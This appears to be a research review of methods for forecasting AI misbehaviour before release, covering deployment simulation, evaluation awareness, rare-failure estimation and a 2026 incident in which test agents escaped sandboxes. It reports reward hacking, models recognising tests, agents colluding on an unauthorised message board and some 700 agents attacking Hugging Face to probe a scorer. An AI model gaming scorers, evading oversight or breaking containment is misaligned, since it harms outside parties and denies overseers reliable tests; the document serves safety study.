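Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, which suggested that the fault had almost disappeared. The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000, three times GPT-5.2's rate. The researchers accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

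To find the source of such errors, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. This should reproduce the model's real rates, apart from chance. If it doesn't, the test environment differs from the real product in some way that matters. Whatever error remains comes from the openings, because people talked to GPT-5.4 about somewhat different things, or in a different way, than they had to GPT-5.2. The two parts multiply:

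$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{unfaithful environment}}$$

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed conversations can therefore explain at most that much of the error for calculator hacking, and the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they sampled replies through different software from what ChatGPT's users get, a problem they have since fixed. That seems plausible, because calculator hacking involves misusing a browser.

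This is good news for OpenAI, because it is easier for a company to improve its software than to predict what its customers will do. But the comparison is weak evidence of how well the method would work for a new kind of product. GPT-5.4 succeeded GPT-5.2 in the same chat service within a few months, so there was little reason for the conversations to change. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in a model's capabilities or tools.

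For a typical misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than between successive models, although the reverse was true for the misbehaviours that varied most. Part of the weekly variation may come from updates to the system prompt, which can change behaviour a great deal, as the Grok case shows. The researchers drew conversation openings from the old model's whole period of use and now think that using only the most recent weeks might have worked better.

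### Searching for misbehaviour nobody has listed

The simulation could also help find failures that nobody is looking for, like the one caused by fine-tuning on insecure code. The replies are real outputs from the new model, so an audit can find faults that never occurred in the original conversations. Calculator hacking is the only significant new misalignment the researchers know of in ChatGPT use during the period. They report that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have found it before release.

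They ran this audit retrospectively, though, and on a single, fairly common fault. They registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new fault at a rate above 0.003%. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases on average, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than 10. The researchers assumed that their audit never misses a fault that occurs at least 10 times. The audit of real conversations found nothing new, as predicted, but an audit that overlooked a new fault would have produced the same result.

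OpenAI has tested how the monitor that looks for misalignment in its coding agents would treat a new kind of misbehaviour. The monitor grades each case from 0 to 4 for severity. Staff removed the description of a known kind of misbehaviour from its instructions, much as Chen and colleagues proposed for their forecasting system. Of the cases that had been graded 3, 95% still received at least a 2, but fewer than half received a 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases graded 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed many of these. OpenAI is developing further checks for milder cases that look unusual.

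### Whether GPT-5.2 could tell that it was being tested

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) note in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. This awareness can grow during training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a large reinforcement learning run in which signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% late in the run.

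Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a complete exchange to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also searched it for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or score the model.

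| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20–26.80% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87–76.03% | 0.84–29.06% |

The model easily recognised traditional tests, and its reasoning suggests that it did so mostly by their format, such as exam questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that it mislabelled as tests often came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

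A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. When asked, GPT-5.2 correctly labelled every reward-hacking test as a test, but its reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment in only 1.2% of them. Recognising the test also matters less in a mathematics competition than in a test for deception.

The simulated conversations closely resemble real ones on all three measures. If anything, the model showed slightly less awareness in the simulation. One reply in the forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues suggested a reason. Models sometimes suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and these surprises seem to be rarer in a simulation that doesn't imitate tools.

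A model might label about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, but for different reasons, so similar averages don't prove that it couldn't tell them apart if it tried. OpenAI ran a stricter check for its coding agents by showing a model the real and simulated versions of the same exchange and asking which was real.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Agents are harder to replay because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, in which the agent reads and changes files, runs programs and contacts other computers. To repeat the task exactly, researchers would have to restore everything as it was at the time. If they gave an unreleased model access to live systems instead, it could leak secrets or destroy data during the test, which is the kind of harm they want to forecast.

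OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. They replayed the last part of each task with GPT-5.5, which was not yet released, while GPT-5.4 played the part of the tools. They gave GPT-5.4 several aids:

- the original record of the task, so that the same command could get the same result, including any temporary failures
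- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where it could run commands
- a searchable collection of real tool calls and responses from other tasks
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the real and simulated endings of the same task and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid seemed to help, and the benefits added up. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real records.

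These results call for some caution because the judge was also based on GPT-5.4, and a model may be poor at spotting mistakes it would make itself. The researchers had also spent eight rounds improving the simulator's instructions, alternating with the judge's. The original record is less useful when the new model takes very different steps from the old one, and surprises seem most likely in those cases.

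OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would behave slightly worse than GPT-5.4 in several categories, with nearly all of the misconduct being low severity. Cases of severity 3 made up 0.01% for both models, and none reached severity 4. Staff then grouped the flagged cases by situation. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or started acting when the user had only asked a question. These descriptions are more useful to a product team than an overall rate. OpenAI considers the results more informative about its internal use than about public use, because its customers give the agent different work.

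### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only a developer has records of recent conversations with its product, so it is hard for anyone else to check its forecasts. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) asked whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their conversations published. The collection is a rather crude substitute, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3% are a single greeting.

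The main study took 100,000 WildChat conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each, and compared how often faults appeared with their rates in real use. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would behave better were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In their companion study of five OpenAI models, Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, even though the original conversations took place long before that fault existed.

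Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for the honesty categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, as one might expect, since this fault consists of hiding uncertainty that the reasoning reveals.

WildChat gave the worst forecasts for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks. For six such categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, Sheahan and Carroll found raw errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to get a rough idea of which faults are common in ordinary chat, but should not rely on it for agents.

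Sheahan and Carroll also used the method to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged the models' replies to 10,000 conversation openings and flagged anything it considered misaligned, without using a fixed list of faults. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misconduct in invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those models had a rank correlation of 0.97. Everyday conversations may reveal a general quality that also governs conduct in dangerous situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or giving in too easily, in which case the agreement is no evidence about rare and serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also concede that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with another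 OpenAI model as judge hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out that bias.

### Use since the study, and the search for independent tests

OpenAI first publicly piloted the method for GPT-5.4. In April 2026 it published forecasts for GPT-5.5 and called the pipeline "still experimental" and sometimes significantly biased. These forecasts cover the model alone, without the filters that block some replies, so OpenAI expected the rates in actual use to be lower.

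OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. OpenAI expected Sol to produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI flagged only these two changes as statistically significant. Its test would flag about one in ten unchanged categories by chance, and it made no correction for testing many categories, so at least one of the two changes could easily be noise.

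The environment has improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2, and most of the remaining error was consistent with chance. This improvement removes much of the problem behind the failed forecast for calculator hacking, but the replay doesn't test a forecast, since the conversations came from GPT-5.5's own real use.

OpenAI never scored its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the pipeline so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. Such changes can greatly affect the forecasts. The April forecast for harassment by GPT-5.5 was 56 cases per 100,000 replies, and the July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6, although OpenAI expected the two models to produce about the same amount of disallowed content on average. A developer could improve its forecasting method and still check old predictions by keeping a frozen copy of the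 old graders and running them once more after release. OpenAI has promised to prioritize such checks in future. So far, GPT-5.4 is the only model in the series with published forecasts that the company made blind and then scored.

No other developer appears to have repeated the study. The nearest independent work comes from the digital bank Nubank, which simulates conversations to screen its customer-service agents before customers use them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. As at OpenAI, tools that would have changed real records returned invented responses. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems and keeping the two in step. Nubank uses the simulation to find faults and choose between versions, but relies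 on live tests for the final decision. Its experience suggests that rehearsing a deployment is useful in practice, but doesn't establish whether simulated rates match real ones.

A replication would be most informative if a company with different users and a different model ran it and published its forecasts before release. It would also need a very large sample to measure rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method, as it has used it, to measure anything rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would be missing from 37% of samples of 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the resulting bias, though this would not reveal failures that depend on abilities or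 tools the old model never had.

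## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of one million, but it should happen about ten times in every 100 million conversations after release. People send language models billions of queries a day, so a popular product could reach 100 million conversations quickly. Tail risk is the risk from failures too rare to show up in an ordinary test sample. Whether ten such failures matter depends on their severity, which could range from a rude reply to working instructions for a chemical weapon.

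Researchers can estimate the rates of rare failures without running hundreds of millions of tests. The estimates are often accurate enough to be useful, but nobody has checked them at close to the scale at which a popular product is used.

### What a clean test can rule out

A test that finds no failures still puts a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

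$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if n test conversations produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After a million clean conversations, the bound is 3 in a million, which would mean 300 failures in 100 million conversations, though the true number could be zero. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million would require 30 million clean conversations, and a single failure among them would raise the bound by more than half, to about 4.7/n.

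Even these figures are optimistic. A million replies taken from 10,000 long conversations amount to fewer than a million independent trials, because failures tend to cluster in particular conversations. The rule also assumes a perfect grader. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 replies, a million replies will produce about 100 false alarms but, for a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies, only 0.1 real cases on average. Someone would have to read every flagged reply to find out whether any was a real failure.

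### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was bad. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal today might get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts that both got refusals may have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in a hundred, and that difference matters a lot for predicting what will happen at a larger scale.

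Their method, developed mainly at Anthropic, works as follows:

1. Draw between 100 and 1,000 prompts from the population of prompts expected in use.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt.
3. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and keep the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
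5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

If the fitted line is $\log(1/n) = a\psi + b$, with a negative, the forecast for the highest elicitation probability among n prompts is

$$Q(n) = \exp\big(-e^{-\psi_n}\big), \qquad \psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same fraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the highest probability is one in a million ($10^{-6}$) among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$) among 1,000 prompts. The exponent has shrunk by a third in magnitude, so the method predicts that each further tenfold increase will also shrink it by a third.

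| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures, and would have no reason to expect that one of the first 100,000 prompts would cause a failure once in 60 attempts.

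The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three known patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail becomes a straight line on this scale. They justify the choice partly by analogy with how a model's errors shrink as training grows, and partly by the fact that it fits.

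They forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, about 1 in 60 for 100,000 prompts in the example. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ. With τ set at 1 in 60, it is one prompt in 100,000. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each prompt once:

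$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

In the example, this is roughly 12% for 100,000 prompts, several times the contribution of the worst prompt alone. Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

### How accurate the extrapolations were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then used small sets of these prompts to forecast the results for much larger sets, and compared the forecasts with the actual results. Their baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and estimates the extremes from its upper end, so the ordinary prompts largely determine the forecast for the worst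 ones. The table converts the average errors into typical multiplicative errors.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6.3 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 19 | 330 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better, but its typical error, a factor of 47, is large compared with the median error of a factor of 1.5 in OpenAI's deployment simulation, which forecast much more common behaviour. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even large multiplicative errors amounted to less than 0.02 in absolute terms. The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so some of the others must have missed by a factor of far more than 47. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, and in a safety forecast it is better to overestimate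 a risk than to underestimate it.

To get these results, the researchers usually took a shortcut and measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, or of a key word within it. They could calculate this directly from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, but a reworded answer with the same content would not count. They therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers to each prompt and counting those that contained the key word anywhere. The typical error for worst-query risk was a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst prompt in the test would remain the worst. When no tested prompt succeeded more than half the time but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The largest set in this test had only 10,000 prompts.

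Jones and colleagues also varied the system prompt instead of the user's request. This is closer to the situation of a developer whose model many operators will configure. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the share of system prompts that would make the model choose the bad option were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with about 12,500 for the baseline. A model's choice between two written options may not show what it would do as an agent.

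The forecasts were less impressive when the researchers used them to decide which of two models should generate attack prompts on a fixed budget. Their choice was right 63% of the time, whereas always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%.

The extrapolations covered at most three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 prompts to 90,000. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would cover six, and in this setting the forecasts tended to overestimate by more as the range grew. Jones and colleagues think that reaching billions would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, which seems optimistic.

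### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe version

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute when the elicitation probability is very low. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much testing a single answer per prompt can miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' refusals, and compared each model's most likely answer to each request with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

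| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models can also change with the number of answers sampled per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, and to more requests beyond that.

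To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They take answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, which produces harmful answers often, and then correct for having done so. Let $p(x \mid c)$ be the probability that the real model gives answer x to prompt c, and $q(x \mid c)$ the probability that the unsafe version does. With k answers from the unsafe version, the estimate of the real model's harm rate is

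$$\hat r(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i)$$

where h is 1 if a judge model considers the answer harmful and 0 if not. An answer that the unsafe version gives 5,000 times as often as the real model counts as only 1/5,000 of a harmful answer.

Suppose the unsafe version gives ten answers, of which six are refusals and four are harmful. The refusals count as zero. If the probability ratios for the harmful answers are 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004, they add up to 0.001, and dividing by ten gives an estimated rate of 0.0001, or one in 10,000. At that rate, ten answers from the real model would contain no harmful ones about 99.9% of the time. Sampling from the unsafe version therefore requires fewer answers, though ten are still too few for a reliable estimate.

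The technique works well only if the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the real model. If the real model sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, most samples won't include that failure and the estimate will usually be too low. So the unsafe version has to fail often but otherwise stay close to the original. The researchers made one by partly removing the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing. They then blended the result with the original model, or switched to the original after the first few tokens, and chose the combination expected to give the least noisy estimates.

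With this method, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the results of direct sampling. They could estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the real model would contain no failures 95% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts on small sets of leading questions, and its advantage was greater for the rarer behaviour.

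Much lower estimates are harder to trust. For one question put to Phi-4, the method estimated a harm rate of 5 in a trillion. The researchers' benchmark was 10,000 direct samples, and by the rule of three, finding no harmful answers in that many samples shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. They excluded prompts with no harmful answers in the benchmark, so the comparison provides little evidence about accuracy in the range where the method would be most useful.

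Small changes in wording made a large difference to the estimated harm rates. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated harm rate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates will exaggerate such jumps, but direct sampling confirmed the pattern. In a subset of 100 requests, with 100 tries per prompt, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and to 31% of their worst rewordings. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

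Rates for many prompts are more informative. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with a harm rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

The researchers estimated F from 30% of the reworded prompts and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% quite accurately. This test was fairly easy because the random split put rewordings of most questions in both groups, and the second group was only about twice as large as the first. The formula also gives a risk of zero for any rate above the highest one in the test. To forecast beyond that point, a developer would need something like Jones and colleagues' fitted line, with elicitation probabilities estimated by importance sampling. Nobody seems to have tested this combination at scale.

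### When only the outputs are visible

An outside auditor usually can't alter a company's model or read its probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and responses. It reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, much as one could work out the share of people taller than two metres by finding the tallest tenth, then the tallest tenth of those, and so on.

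The method needs a population of prompts with known probabilities, so the researchers construct one. They draw 200 random numbers, and a fixed rule based on a small open model's vocabulary turns these into a prompt of 40 tokens. They then send 1,000 such prompts to the target model and score the responses for severity, for example by length. The 100 prompts with the longest responses set the first threshold. By making small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, and keeping only changes whose responses stay above the threshold, they build a new set of 1,000. They repeat this until at least a tenth of the set reaches the length they care about. After j rounds of tightening, the estimate is

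$$\hat p = 0.1^{\,j} \times (\text{share of the last set that reaches the target})$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, three rounds raised the threshold from 492 tokens to 1,022 and then 2,243. About 23% of the final set ran to at least 6,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.001 × 0.233, or 2.3 in 10,000. This took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same number of queries would have found less than one case on average. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort reached 20,000 tokens on an estimated 1.3% of prompts. In nearly all of these cases, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no answer.

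Eshra and colleagues tested only over-long and repetitive output. These failures suit the search because their severity rises gradually, so there is always an increase to follow. A failure that appears all at once, such as the hostility that Betley's team tied to a trigger phrase, would give the search nothing to follow unless someone found a score that rises as prompts get closer to the trigger.

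The estimated rates also apply only to the constructed prompts, which are strings of tokens that hardly anyone would type. Building the prompts from a different model's vocabulary changed the estimated rate of over-long answers from 30.5% to 1.8% for one model and from 54.5% to 0.9% for another. The researchers say their figures don't estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment. A fixed population of prompts can still help compare models or check whether a repair worked. In principle, an auditor could use the same stepwise search on realistic prompts, but would need a way to make small changes to a real conversation while keeping it realistic.

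### Access, cost and range

The table compares what each method requires and how far researchers have checked it against direct results.

| Method | Access needed | Cost in the experiments | Range checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling with the rule of three | Outputs | About 3/p clean samples to bound a rate at p | Limited by budget |
| Jones and colleagues, fixed sentences | The probabilities the model gives to a chosen text | 100 to 1,000 prompts, one pass each | 90,000 prompts, or 500,000 for aggregate risk |
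| Jones and colleagues, repeated sampling | Outputs | 100 to 500 answers per prompt | 10,000 prompts |
| Angell and colleagues | The model's weights | 500 to 1,000 answers per prompt, plus the search for an unsafe version | Rates down to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Eshra and colleagues | Outputs | 200 to 3,700 queries in the main runs | Four comparisons with direct sampling |

Repeated sampling saves less compute than it first appears to. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts takes as much compute as sampling one answer to each of 100,000 prompts, and the wider sample measures aggregate risk at that scale without extrapolation. Repeated sampling is more useful when the forecast covers far more answers than were sampled, or when the developer wants to know which prompts are dangerous. The developer also has an advantage over outsiders, because only someone with the weights can build the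 unsafe version of the model that importance sampling requires.

Researchers have also begun to study how to score such estimates. The Brier score is nearly useless here, since a forecaster who always answers "zero" gets an almost perfect score on a one-in-a-million event. Log loss has the opposite problem, because it gives an infinite penalty for a mistaken zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ that stays finite at zero and treats a tenfold error about equally across that range. Users can also choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates, which suits safety decisions because a missed danger usually does more harm than a false alarm.

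### What the forecasts take for granted

All these methods measure risk for a particular population of prompts, and real use may differ. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts. In the tail, even a tiny change in use can dominate the total. Suppose a model fails once in 10 million conversations, and then one conversation in 1,000 moves to a new kind of task on which it fails once in 10,000 times. The new task adds

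$$0.001 \times 0.0001 = 10^{-7}$$

to the overall rate and so doubles it, though a million test conversations from before the change would contain no examples of the task.

The extrapolation also assumes that the pattern among the worst tested prompts continues among untested ones. The line is fitted to ten data points, and Jones and colleagues found that many but not all of their data sets followed such a line. The forecast can be an overestimate, because with enough prompts the line always predicts that one will succeed nearly every time, even if the model lacks the knowledge to give a correct answer. In the example above, the forecast for a billion prompts is about 45%. Underestimates are more dangerous. If one prompt in 10 million contains a phrase that switches the model's behaviour completely, the top ten scores among 1,000 ordinary prompts will not reflect its effect. Multiplying the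 forecast by a safety factor would cover ordinary errors in the fit but not a separate group of prompts missing from the test.

These methods also require someone to specify the behaviour in advance. Jones and colleagues needed a target sentence or key word, Angell and colleagues needed a judge and a direction in the activations, and Eshra and colleagues needed a severity score. The people who trained GPT-4o on insecure code could not have learned from any of these methods that they should look for praise of Hitler. The audit in OpenAI's deployment simulation does look for faults that nobody has specified, but Williams and colleagues rely on it only for faults that occur at a rate above about 0.003%. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using methods from statistical physics to explore unusual outputs as well as to estimate their probabilities. According to Angell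 and colleagues, its experiments concern how readable the output is in a model trained on simple stories, so the approach has not yet been tested on a rare safety failure.

The most serious assumption for misuse is that nobody is searching for the worst prompt. The attack prompts in Jones and colleagues' main test were written independently, without feedback on which earlier ones had come close. A real attacker can see what almost worked, adjust it and try again. If a prompt succeeds once in 60 attempts on average, someone who repeats it 200 times has a 97% chance of at least one success. If that person then posts it online, a prompt that made up one in 100,000 of the tested population can quickly become common. A model that behaved badly only when its input contained some rare sign of real deployment, as Hubinger fears, would break the assumption in a similar way, because its failures would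 be concentrated in inputs that testers can't sample.

Developers can search for bad prompts by optimising for failure instead of sampling at random. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too unusual ever to occur in practice, and can miss real ones if it covers the wrong prompts. It also doesn't give a failure rate, which developers need to forecast for accidental failures in ordinary use. For deliberate misuse, it may be more useful to know how much effort an attacker would need.

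Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to measure after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in real traffic, refit the line as new prompts arrive, and estimate how much longer the model can run before a failure becomes likely. This monitoring would catch gradual changes in what people ask, and it would soon draw on a far larger sample than any test before release. It would not warn of a failure that happens without near misses beforehand.

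## Long-running agents: from the Hugging Face break-in to GPT-6 Astra

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and that OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. The forecasting methods described so far deal mostly with single replies and treat each conversation as separate, but this attack lasted about three days and involved hundreds of agents that communicated with one another.

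The agents were attempting ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the incident centered on difficult ExploitGym problems. OpenAI had set out to measure its models' hacking capability, but it also learned about a propensity, in this case what the models did when they couldn't solve the problem.

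### What the testers took for granted

Testing a model's hacking ability is safe only if the agents stay inside a sandbox, an environment from which they can't reach other people's computers. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published its investigation of the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

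A forecast that treated the agents as independent would almost certainly not have predicted that number. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking an outside company, the expected number of attackers would be 1.2, and the chance of ten or more would be below one in a million. But if agents can read each other's messages, one agent's idea becomes part of the next agent's input, and failures cluster. The average misbehaviour rate per task then gives little idea of how large the worst event could be.

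*GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, summarises the sequence as agents with an impossible task looking for a way out and ending up collaborating. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. This resembles reward hacking, since the agents put their effort into the scoring instead of the problem. Anyone who knows how reinforcement learning works could have expected some interest in the scorer, but it would have been much harder to predict that agents would break into another company to learn about it.

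The conclusion about motive is also an inference. Investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, according to the news site Transformer, and such reasoning may not fully explain why a model acts as it does.

There had been warnings about sandboxes. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released a benchmark of whether agents can break out of them. In April it described an agent in one of its own sandboxes that had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) attributes the breaches to a configuration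 error that left an outside firm's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic did not disclose the breaches until the end of July, too late to help OpenAI.

A careful forecaster in early July therefore had good reason to doubt that isolation would hold, though none of these warnings concerned hundreds of agents acting together.

AISI then had its own incident while running one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* dates the challenge to 28 July, after the Hugging Face break-in became public and a week after AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

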